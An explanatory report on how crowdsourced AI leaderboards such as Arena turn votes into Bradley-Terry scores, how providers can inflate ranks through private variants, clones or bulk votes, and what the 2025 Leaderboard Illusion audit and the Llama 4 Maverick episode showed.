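# Dilution attacks on crowdsourced model leaderboards and preference data

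## How votes become ranks and what dilution means

A dilution attack raises a competitor's place in a ranking by adding favourable samples, or extra chances at a favourable result, to the pool used to compute the ranking, while leaving all the unfavourable samples in. One target is the arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models that a website computes from its visitors' votes between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Developers also train models on such votes, so the same tactic can affect a model's behaviour as well as its rank.

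The largest such platform is Arena, which researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that consumers, investors and AI companies treat these rankings as credible evidence of quality. A provider, the company or group that submits models for ranking, therefore has a commercial reason to care about moving up a few places. How easily it can do so depends on how the platform converts votes into ranks.

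### From a vote to a score

A visitor types any prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, for a tie, or to mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the visitor never chooses the pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. One such comparison, ending in one vote, is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the platform in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), also used keywords to filter out conversations containing the name of a model or company.

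Each model's share of wins would make a poor ranking, because a model that met weak opponents would look better than an equal one that met strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If model i has strength a_i and model j has strength a_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j)))

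Two models of equal strength are equally likely to win. As the gap in strength widens, the stronger model's chance of winning approaches 100%. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding the same constant to every model's strength doesn't change them. Analysts therefore set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

The platform can't observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if i wins 58 of 100 battles, the estimated gap is ln(58/42), or about 0.32. With hundreds of models, a computer solves for all the strengths together. In the plain version of the fit, the estimated strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal its recorded number. A surprising win therefore raises a model's strength more than an expected one does.

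A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, announced this rule in its post *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), along with the move to Bradley-Terry. Until then the site had used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS justified the change by noting that it had the complete history of battles and that most models, unlike chess players, do not change. Under the new method the order of votes does not matter, so a favourable vote does not lose weight as it ages.

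The platform does not show all pairs of models equally often, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in the fit by the inverse of the probability that the platform would draw that pair. A vote on a pair that comes up once in a thousand battles counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that comes up once in a hundred. Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but does not in itself raise it.

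The last step converts each strength to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying the strength by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant gives the Arena score. The constant is 1,000 in the platform's own notebook code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the rescaling "purely cosmetic", since it leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. The gap of 0.32 in the example becomes 56 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points to 51.4%.

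### How precise a score is

Every score comes from a limited number of votes, so it has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues compute this margin with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if voters do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They chose this method over resampling because it gave smaller margins of error in simulations with many votes.

A hand calculation gives the rough size. A battle that a model has probability p of winning contributes p(1 − p) units of information about that model's strength, and the variance of the estimate is approximately one divided by the sum of these contributions. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use this approximation for arena data. Take a model with 3,000 battles against opponents of equal strength:

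- Each battle contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sum is 750.
- The standard error of the strength is 1/√750, or 0.0365.
- Multiplying by 174 gives a standard error of about 6 points on the Elo scale.

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here roughly 12 points. Arena's published margins are close to those calculated by hand. In mid-November 2026 it listed a margin of 10 points for a model with 3,995 votes and 5 points for one with 20,779 votes, while the hand calculation gives 11 and 4.7. Ties account for part of the difference in the first case, because half a win varies less than a whole win or a loss. On the version of the board without ties, Arena showed a margin of 13 points for a model with 3,309 votes, slightly more than the calculation predicts. At any vote count, halving the error takes four times as many battles.

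### Why places change hands easily

The six-point standard error of a model with 3,000 battles matters because the leading models' scores are close together. In March 2026 Hays and colleagues reported that the first-ranked model on Arena had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place. By mid-November the first model scored 1526 and the twentieth 1487, which is about two points per place and implies a win rate of 56%. The standard error therefore spans two or three places near the top. If two models with 3,000 battles each are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points, and chance decides which appears higher.

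Collecting more votes does not remove the difficulty as long as new models keep arriving. The 427 models on the November board form some 91,000 pairs, so nine million votes come to about a hundred per pair on average. Hays and colleagues give the typical range as tens to hundreds. The joint fit helps a great deal by pooling information across opponents, but a newly listed model still begins with a few thousand battles. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a model onto the board with as few as 1,000.

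Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above the model's own, and the worst is calculated the same way from the other end. In mid-November, the model in 24th place had a score of 1485 with a margin of 10, and its spread ran from 9th to 50th. The rank column still gives each model a single number with no ties, and that number is the easiest to quote in an announcement. A provider can gain a visible result from a small distortion. In the same table, ten extra points would have lifted the 20th model level with the 9th and 10th.

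### Dilution and suppression

Someone can distort a vote count in two ways without changing anyone's mind. Dilution means raising one's standing by adding favourable samples or extra chances to the pool, while suppression means doing so by removing or blocking unfavourable samples. Suppose a pool holds 60 favourable votes and 40 unfavourable ones. Adding 100 favourable votes raises the favourable share to 80% (160 of 200), and so does deleting 25 unfavourable votes (60 of 75).

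Dilution takes four times as many votes as deletion in this example. In general, reaching a share t by adding votes takes t/(1 − t) times as many as reaching it by deleting them. For a target of 90%, the ratio is nine, and an attacker must add 300 votes or delete 34. Close to 50%, the two methods take nearly the same number of votes, and at 58% the ratio is 1.4. These lower targets are the relevant ones for an arena because a leading model beats its near rivals only slightly more than half the time. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, where five well-chosen deletions or nine well-chosen additions were enough to change the model in first place.

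Dilution takes more effort than deleting votes, but it requires no control over other people's votes. Deleting votes requires access to the platform's records or some way to keep critics from voting. Adding votes or models requires only the access the site already gives visitors and providers. Dilution also leaves less evidence, since an auditor who checks every unfavourable vote will find them all in place.

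On an arena leaderboard dilution can take three routes:

- **Private variants.** A provider tests several versions of a model under anonymous labels and publishes only the one that scored highest, a practice whose best-known case is the 27 variants that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, traced to Meta before the release of Llama 4.
- **Near-copies.** A provider openly enters identical or nearly identical copies of one model, known as clones, and benefits from whichever copy lands highest.
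- **Bulk votes.** Someone casts large numbers of votes for a chosen model, by hand or through automated accounts.

Bulk voting adds favourable votes for one model, as in the count of 60 and 40. The other two routes, submitting extra variants or copies, rely on chance. Each variant or copy is rated on its own set of battles, so its score has its own error of several points up or down. The provider benefits from whichever one scores highest by luck, even if every vote is honest.

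### Withheld scores, a borderline case

Private variants fit the definitions less neatly than the other two routes do. In private testing, the platform runs an unreleased model in ordinary battles under an anonymous label and sends the result only to the model's provider. Arena's policy lets providers test multiple variants this way before a release. A variant reaches the public board only if the provider releases it, so the losing variants' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues describe this as selective disclosure and score retraction, and ask the platform to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants. Arena replied that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

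To a reader of the leaderboard, this looks like suppression because the provider chose to keep unfavourable measurements off the board. The same complaint is common in medicine, where a company that runs ten trials and publishes only the best one misleads its readers even if that trial was sound.

The votes on the published model count against that classification. If voters split 60 to 40 on it, the record still includes all 40 unfavourable votes. Publishing the lower-scoring models wouldn't reduce the best model's score either. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, to Chatbot Arena in March 2025, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052. A provider with these results would have a top score of 1069 whether it published both or only the better one. Arena objected that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no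 evidence of a real difference. That is correct. Because the models were identical, the whole 17-point difference was luck, yet it was large enough for four other models to rank between the two copies.

In Hays and colleagues' analysis, providers hide nothing and every copy appears on the public board, yet an extra copy can still improve a provider's chance of first place because it adds another draw. Singh and colleagues' mathematical analysis likewise traces the inflation to publishing the highest of several noisy estimates as though it were an ordinary single one. It therefore makes sense to treat private testing followed by selection as dilution. This classification also affects how to correct the ranking. Suppression calls for restoring what someone removed, but here the published model's record is complete, so a correction has to start from the number of attempts or from new votes.

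The distinction is less clear if the pool is meant to measure a provider's whole development run rather than one released model. The losing variants' battles should then count as evidence, and hiding them is suppression in the plain sense. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning how many attempts lie behind an inflated score, so they cannot tell how far to discount it, even though secrecy does not cause the inflation.

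Early withdrawal is even closer to suppression, because it prevents unfavourable samples from being collected. Arena tests an unreleased model until its rating stabilises or the provider withdraws it, so a provider can end a test that is going badly before the remaining votes come in. Providers can't do this with models that are already public, because Arena does not pause or stop those tests once they begin, and it releases the score at the end.

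The practice also overlaps with ordinary product development. Variants from one training run can differ in real quality, and a provider that releases the one people prefer has served its users. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections to Singh and colleagues' simulation, distinguishes such real differences from luck in a finite sample and argues that helping to find the best model is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is sound, but a private test score does not show how much of the result comes from quality and how much from luck. The highest-scoring variant is probably somewhat better than the others and somewhat luckier. Only votes collected after the choice can separate the two, because luck in the old battles does not carry over to new ones.

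## What was found on Chatbot Arena in 2024 and 2025

Most of what outsiders know about private testing on Chatbot Arena comes from an audit that Singh and colleagues published in April 2025. They combined records of about two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that a few large companies had tested many unreleased models at once, which gave those companies more data and more chances at a high score. Arena published a point-by-point reply that contested some of the numbers, but the larger disagreement is about whether the practice was fair and how much it mattered.

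Eight of the audit's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and some of them had been entering Cohere's models on the board since March 2024. In late 2024 they noticed that one of these models, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. They asked the organisers about it in November and learned then that some providers were testing several variants in private. The authors disclose this history. They also list every code name they attributed to a provider, with sample answers, and invite providers to correct mistakes.

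### How the auditors identified private models

Arena appears to remove private battles from the data it releases, so the two million records are of little use for finding unreleased models. The evidence for private testing comes from a much smaller sample. Between January and March 2025, the authors used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day. In March they gathered roughly 500 more from the vision board, which ranks models on prompts that include images.

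In each battle, the script asked both models who they were, and one version of the prompt also asked who had trained them. The script then asked a question so easy that the answers would tie, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. After the vote, an unreleased model appeared under a code name such as "kronus" or "goblin", and the authors assigned it to a provider if its answers consistently named one. These votes should not have counted towards the ranking because the models had revealed their identities.

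Some attributions have much more evidence behind them than others. Kronus named Meta as its maker in 73 answers, and goblin named Google in 170. Seven code names beginning with "unicorn-engine", all included in Meta's total, rest on only 18 answers altogether, two of them on a single answer each. A model's answers about its origin can also be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, which forward a prompt to some other model, gave answers that named ChatGPT or a Google model, and the authors reassigned them by hand. Two Nvidia test models gave their name as Llama Nemotron because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama. Another company's model built the same way might have answered only "Llama" and been counted as Meta's.

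The sample probably missed more models than it attributed to the wrong company. Models under fourteen other code names gave no usable answer, and the script could only find models that happened to come up. As a rough check, the script's count of six Cohere models can be compared with Arena's statement that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine pre-release models since January 2025. Arena's period ran about a month longer, which may explain part of the gap. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the audit's figures, but not the count for Meta.

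### Who tested, and how much

The table gives the number of private models traced to selected providers on the main board. For each provider, it also gives the highest share of a day's battles in which a single model, public or private, appeared.

| Provider | Private models, main board | Highest daily share of battles | Sampled battles behind that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% | 27 of 151 |
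| Google | 10 | 34.2% | 52 of 152 |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% | 27 of 165 |
| Cohere | 4 | 10.9% | 18 of 165 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% | 34 of 100 |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% | 22 of 100 |
| Reka | 1 | 3.3% | 5 of 151 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16.2% | 29 of 179 |
| Allen AI | 0 | 3.4% | 6 of 175 |

Meta also had 16 private models on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues place the 27 text models in a single month, March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. But their records include battles on 17 February with one of the 27, code-named "frost", so testing began earlier. Most of Google's ten were versions of Gemini, its proprietary model family. Singh and colleagues submitted Cohere's four themselves to measure the benefit of private testing. Cohere had never tested a private variant before this study.

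*The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic labs and inferred that Arena had told only certain providers about private testing. The sample supports this only weakly, because the paper also traced no private model to Anthropic, Mistral or DeepSeek, and the organisers are unlikely to have overlooked Anthropic. University groups also usually have fewer variants to choose between and less commercial reason to hide them.

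No comparable sample exists for 2024, only a pattern in the rankings. Google's Gemini Exp 1114 took first place on 14 November 2024. A new version of ChatGPT-4o displaced it on 20 November, and Gemini Exp 1121 retook the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that a provider could hardly top the board twice within about a week unless it was testing several variants in parallel. This is plausible, since developing a large model takes longer than a week. But a company with a steady supply of new checkpoints could have produced the same sequence by submitting them one after another, so the dates are weak evidence of how many variants were in testing.

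### Whether everyone could do it

Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured selected providers. Arena replied that it had published its rules for evaluating unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It said that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, if Arena has capacity, and that larger labs submit more models because they develop more.

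Both accounts can be true. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that all providers may test multiple variants before a release. The published rules had evidently not made this clear. A provider reading them in 2024 would have learned that Arena tested unreleased models, but not necessarily that a company could enter 27 of them. Cohere found out by asking, after it had been submitting models for eight months.

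Arena also pointed out that Cohere ran nine pre-release tests, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is good evidence that a mid-sized company could get access in 2025, but weaker evidence of equal treatment, because Singh and colleagues had entered several of those models as probes for their audit after learning that the option existed. They report no case in which Arena refused a provider's request. Their evidence shows unequal use and, in Cohere's case, unequal knowledge, but not that Arena denied anyone the same chance.

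The effect on the ranking may be similar either way, because a provider that does not know it is allowed to enter more variants gets no extra chances at a lucky score.

### More variants collect more data

Submitting many models gives a provider more data as well as a better chance at a high score. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt the model receives in battles, even if it never releases the model. A provider whose model runs on a third party's servers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a share. Under Arena's policy at the time, that share was 20% of the data involving the provider's own models, including the votes.

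Each additional variant lets a provider collect more prompts. When Cohere increased its private variants from one to three, the proportion of prompts it collected rose slightly more than threefold, from 5.9% to 19.4%. This gain does not depend on luck. Votes collected after the provider chooses a variant can correct the winner's score, but the provider still keeps the prompts that the losing variants received.

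The amount of data also depends on how often the platform shows each model. The highest daily rates in the table range from 3.3% for Reka to 34% for Google and OpenAI. Google's figure comes from an unreleased model code-named "enigma", and OpenAI's from a preview of GPT-4.5 on 28 February 2025, one day after the date in the model's name.

These peaks overstate the typical difference. They come only from days with at least 100 sampled battles, but a rate of 34% in 100 battles still has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each peak is also the highest rate for any of a provider's models on any day, which biases it upwards, most of all for providers such as Google that had dozens of models in the sample. Still, chance variation of that size could not raise a rate of 3% to 34%.

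Adding up the appearances of a provider's variants on one day gives a better sense of how much traffic they could absorb. The script sampled 152 battles on 31 January, each with two models, for a total of 304 slots. Enigma and goblin, both unreleased Google models, filled 88 of them, or 29%. On 12 March, three of Meta's variants filled 59 of 304 slots, or 19%. These models appeared more often than usual on those days, so their average shares must have been lower.

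Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, regardless of provider, to give users a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of the best. This explanation fits a well-known model with an established score better than it fits enigma, which had no public rank. New models do need votes quickly, and Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule that would favour pairs whose results are still uncertain. But Reka's peak of 3.3% was also for an unreleased model. Early votes may have already placed that model low, but the published information does not establish why the two unreleased models were shown at such different rates.

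Retirement widens the gap, because a model that Arena no longer shows collects no prompts. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues found this low rate among 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 89% of fully open-source models, a moderate difference between the groups. Arena agreed to mark retired models explicitly.

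Retiring models can also change the ranking. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation of 2,000 battles among four models in which the mix of two kinds of task gradually changed. Retiring one model halfway through altered the final order, because its old results no longer reflected the tasks that voters were setting. By design, the models had sharply different strengths on the two kinds of task, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it was on the real leaderboard.

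### The shares of data, and the dispute over open models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated each provider's share of the data by counting the battles that its public models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the leading academic and non-profit labs, at less than 1%. Because the published counts omit private battles, the estimates probably understate the data that went to companies with many private variants.

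Arena's clearest factual objection concerned the share of open models on the leaderboard. Arena said the audit put open-source models at only 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The smaller figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, about two percentage points below Arena's figure.

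Arena was right to object to the 8.8% figure as a measure of all open models, but a disparity remains after correcting it. The other 119 models on the board were proprietary and received 61.4% of the data. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.7 times as many prompts as an open one, or 1.5 times on Arena's figures. Quality could explain some of this gap, since Arena deliberately shows stronger models more often. The concentration of data in a few companies is more striking than the gap between open and proprietary models, and Arena's reply did not dispute the shares for OpenAI and Google.

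### What the data is worth

Prompts from one month would have little value the next if visitors asked entirely different things. "The Leaderboard Illusion" tested for repetition in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, removing duplicates within a month eliminated about a fifth of the prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when near-identical wording was included.

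The mix of prompts also changes over longer periods. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A provider with a continuous supply of recent prompts can follow these shifts, which an old public release would not show. Even without training on the prompts directly, the provider can use them to decide which kinds of training data to emphasise or as a pattern for synthetic examples.

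To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training mixes, and the rest was Cohere's own instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and code data. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the Arena team had selected from its users' submissions. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

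The model without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and to 49.9% with 70%, level with Llama. The total improvement is a relative gain of 112%, the figure in the paper's abstract, and nearly three quarters of it came with the first 30% of Arena data. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

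Arena objected to treating this as a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items that uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, and Arena called it unrepresentative of the live platform. The objection is fair as a correction to the 112% figure, which is a relative change in win rate against one weak opponent rather than a change in Arena score.

The objection is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the experiment. The Arena team built ArenaHard to predict its own rankings, and the test's published correlation with them is 98.6%. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, so it does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would improve as much with human voters. Training might teach the model habits that GPT-4o rewards and people ignore. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by entering the three models in the arena, but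 they report no such test. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that Arena data helps on Arena-style prompts, but it does not measure how many points a model would gain in the arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also argues that the gain was narrow. The three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so Arena data brought no improvement there. The paper interprets this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model improves on the test it was tuned for without improving more generally. MMLU is a poor way to check that interpretation, because a model can become more helpful in conversation without learning more facts. Conversations from people outside the arena would have made a better comparison.

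### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, shortly after the tests of its 27 private variants. In the announcement, it gave an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two models available that day. That put Maverick in second place, and *Arena (AI platform)* notes that it beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the Maverick that developers could download. Meta described this version in the small print as optimised for conversation, and it appeared on the leaderboard as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

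People who compared the two soon noticed that the ranked version wrote longer, chattier answers with many emojis. Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles for others to inspect. Arena wrote on X that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from providers. It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was a customised model optimised for human preference. Arena also announced changes to its policy and added the downloadable version to the board. TechCrunch reported on 11 April that the downloadable version ranked 32nd, behind models that were many months old.

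The gap between second and 32nd place is too large to be explained by luck in a few thousand battles. Most of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. The case therefore goes beyond best-of-N selection, the practice of publishing only the top-scoring variant. Meta had tuned a model to voters' taste, and readers of the leaderboard could easily mistake its rank for that of the model they could download. Private testing gave Meta feedback on dozens of variants, which may have helped it find a style voters liked. Outsiders do not know which of the 27 code-named models, if any, became the ranked version.

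A Meta spokesperson told reporters at the time that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied that the company had trained on test sets. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, he blamed differences between cloud services for results that others could not reproduce. That explanation does not apply to the ranking, because Meta had disclosed in small print that the ranked model was a separate version.

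In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was speaking about Llama 4's benchmarks in general. His description matches what Meta did with Maverick on Chatbot Arena, but it adds no detail about the private variants or how Meta chose among them.

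### Arena's customers in 2026

Arena was still a university project when the auditors collected their data. It became a company in April 2025, the same month as the audit and the Maverick dispute. In May it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. When it announced the round, LMArena promised a neutral platform and wrote that it should never sacrifice the community's trust for commercial success.

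In September 2025 Arena launched its first commercial product, a service that AI labs and other companies pay for to have their models evaluated with feedback from Arena's users. By December the service had annualised revenue of more than $30 million, according to the company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. The release lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations that work with Arena and use its evaluations to improve their models. All three also appear on the public leaderboard.

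Arena has grown quickly since then. The January 2026 funding round valued the company at $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

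None of this shows that a paying customer has received a better rank. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to prevent that, since labs buy its evaluations partly because of the public ranking's reputation. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules than individual scores. The companies with the most variants to test are potentially Arena's best customers, and they also gain most from generous limits on testing. Constantin notes that customers pay by usage rather than by subscription. A strict limit on variants per provider would therefore directly reduce Arena's income if it covered paid evaluations.

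## How much picking the best of many private tests raises a score

Suppose a provider tests several equally good variants, gives each the same number of battles and releases the one with the highest score. The variants' scores differ only by luck, so the released model's score will on average be too high. This excess, called the selection bias, depends on the standard error of a single score and on the number of variants. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues estimated it at about 18 points and Arena at about 11. Their public dispute was about a much larger figure, 100 points, which came from a simulation of something else.

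### The gain from luck alone

Let all the variants have the same true score μ. Variant k then has a measured score of μ + σz_k, where σ is the standard error and z_k is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of N scores exceeds the true score by an average of

σ × m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, all N independent draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N. This gives the whole distribution of the maximum, and m_N is its average. For two draws the average is 1/√π, or 0.56. For larger N a computer works it out numerically.

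A common shortcut replaces m_N with √(2 ln N), which is in fact an upper limit. An appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof, which for standard normal draws runs as follows:

- Take any positive number d. The quantity e^(d × maximum) is one of the N terms e^(d × z_k), so it cannot exceed their sum.
- Each term averages e^(d²/2), so the sum averages N × e^(d²/2).
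- The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms therefore gives d × m_N ≤ ln N + d²/2.
- Dividing by d gives m_N ≤ (ln N)/d + d/2. The right-hand side is smallest when d = √(2 ln N), and there it equals √(2 ln N).

The first step replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms, which makes the limit too high for realistic numbers of variants. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction to subtract from the limit, (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), where γ is about 0.577. For 50 variants, the limit is 2.80 and the correction is 0.49, which leaves 2.31, close to the exact value of 2.25.

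The table applies the exact value and the shortcut to a standard error of 6.34 points, Singh and colleagues' figure for a model with 3,000 battles.

| Equally good variants | Exact expected maximum | √(2 ln N) | Exact gain in points | Gain by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 12.7 | 16.3 |
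| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 14.3 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 15.9 | 19.2 |

The first few variants bring most of the benefit. Picking the best of ten variants raises a score by almost 10 points, and adding another 40 variants raises it by fewer than five more. A provider with 27 equally good variants, the number traced to Meta, would gain about 13 points. Near the top of the leaderboard, where places were about two points apart in mid-November 2026, that would move it up about six places.

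The number of votes matters more. The standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so the gain doubles if each variant gets a quarter as many. Both sides of the dispute assumed 3,000 votes, but Arena wrote in its reply that it had been announcing pre-release models after 2,000, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes, the best of 50 equally strong variants gains 17 points instead of 14. With 1,000, the minimum for a listing under Arena's current policy, it gains 25.

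The calculation assumes that the errors in the variants' scores are independent. This is wrong for a fixed exam, where sibling models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, but in an arena each variant plays its own battles. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to a public set of 135,632 battles among 52 models, then resampled the battles 2,000 times to check whether the errors of models from the same provider were correlated. The correlations for the five pairs they examined were between −0.05 and −0.02, and their method of fixing the scale produces about −0.02 by itself. They note that a result near zero is partly automatic because the battles are separate. Even so, independence is a reasonable assumption for an arena, and luck tends to raise the best score more with each extra variant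 there than on a fixed exam with the same standard error.

Retests on public benchmarks show this effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half, and rescored the leader on the other. The leader's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The error is smaller when all the tasks are used. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

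The leader of an arena leaderboard would have a slightly inflated score even if every provider had submitted only one model, because ranking 173 entries and quoting the first favors the luckiest among close rivals. Private testing adds to this inflation.

### The disputed 100 points

The 100-point figure comes from a simulation by Singh and colleagues. For every N from 1 to 50, they drew N true Arena scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. Their main text and its summary box say that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but an appendix on the same simulation puts the gain at 50 points for 20 variants. These figures cannot both be right, because testing 20 variants cannot produce a smaller gain than testing 10 from the same distribution. The most likely explanation is that a revision missed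 some passages. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, gives the graph's result as 100 points for 20 variants. The text of Singh and colleagues' slides for NeurIPS 2025 does not give a number of points.

Dividing each gain by the expected maximum gives the standard deviation that the simulation must have used. It is 65 points for the version in the main text, 27 for the one in the appendix and 54 for the one Arena described. Arena's central objection was, correctly, that this number was arbitrary and determined the entire result. The gain is the chosen standard deviation multiplied by m_N, so a different choice could have produced 10 points or 500. A standard deviation of 65 also looks too large for variants from one development run. Two such variants would differ by 73 points on average, more than the 56 points that separated first place from twentieth in March 2026.

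A more basic limitation is that the simulation includes no votes, so its scores contain no random error from voting. It draws true scores and picks the highest, so the winner's gain is real, at least as measured by the preferences of the site's voters. The simulation shows that choosing among different models helps a provider, but it cannot show that the chosen model's score is too high.

Arena's simulation measured only the effect of luck. Its staff used real Chatbot Arena data to set up artificial battles, entered identical models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the outcomes. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high. The technical note calls this effect "an order of magnitude less than claimed", but it compares a result for identical variants with a claim about different ones. For identical variants, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points,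 which would have been 14.3 with the exact expected maximum instead of the shortcut.

| Calculation | What differs between variants | Variants | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | True quality only | 10 | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix on the same simulation | True quality only | 20 | 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | Luck only | 50 | 17.7 |
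| Exact expected maximum | Luck only | 50 | 14.3 |
| Arena's simulation | Luck only | 50 | About 11 |

The three estimates of luck are within seven points of one another. Ties, which reduce the noise, probably account for some of the remaining difference between 14 and 11. Arena's published margins from November 2026 imply a standard error of about 5.9 points at 3,000 votes, which would lower the exact gain to 13. Chance could explain the rest if Arena ran its simulation only a few times, because the highest of 50 scores varies by about three points from one run to the next.

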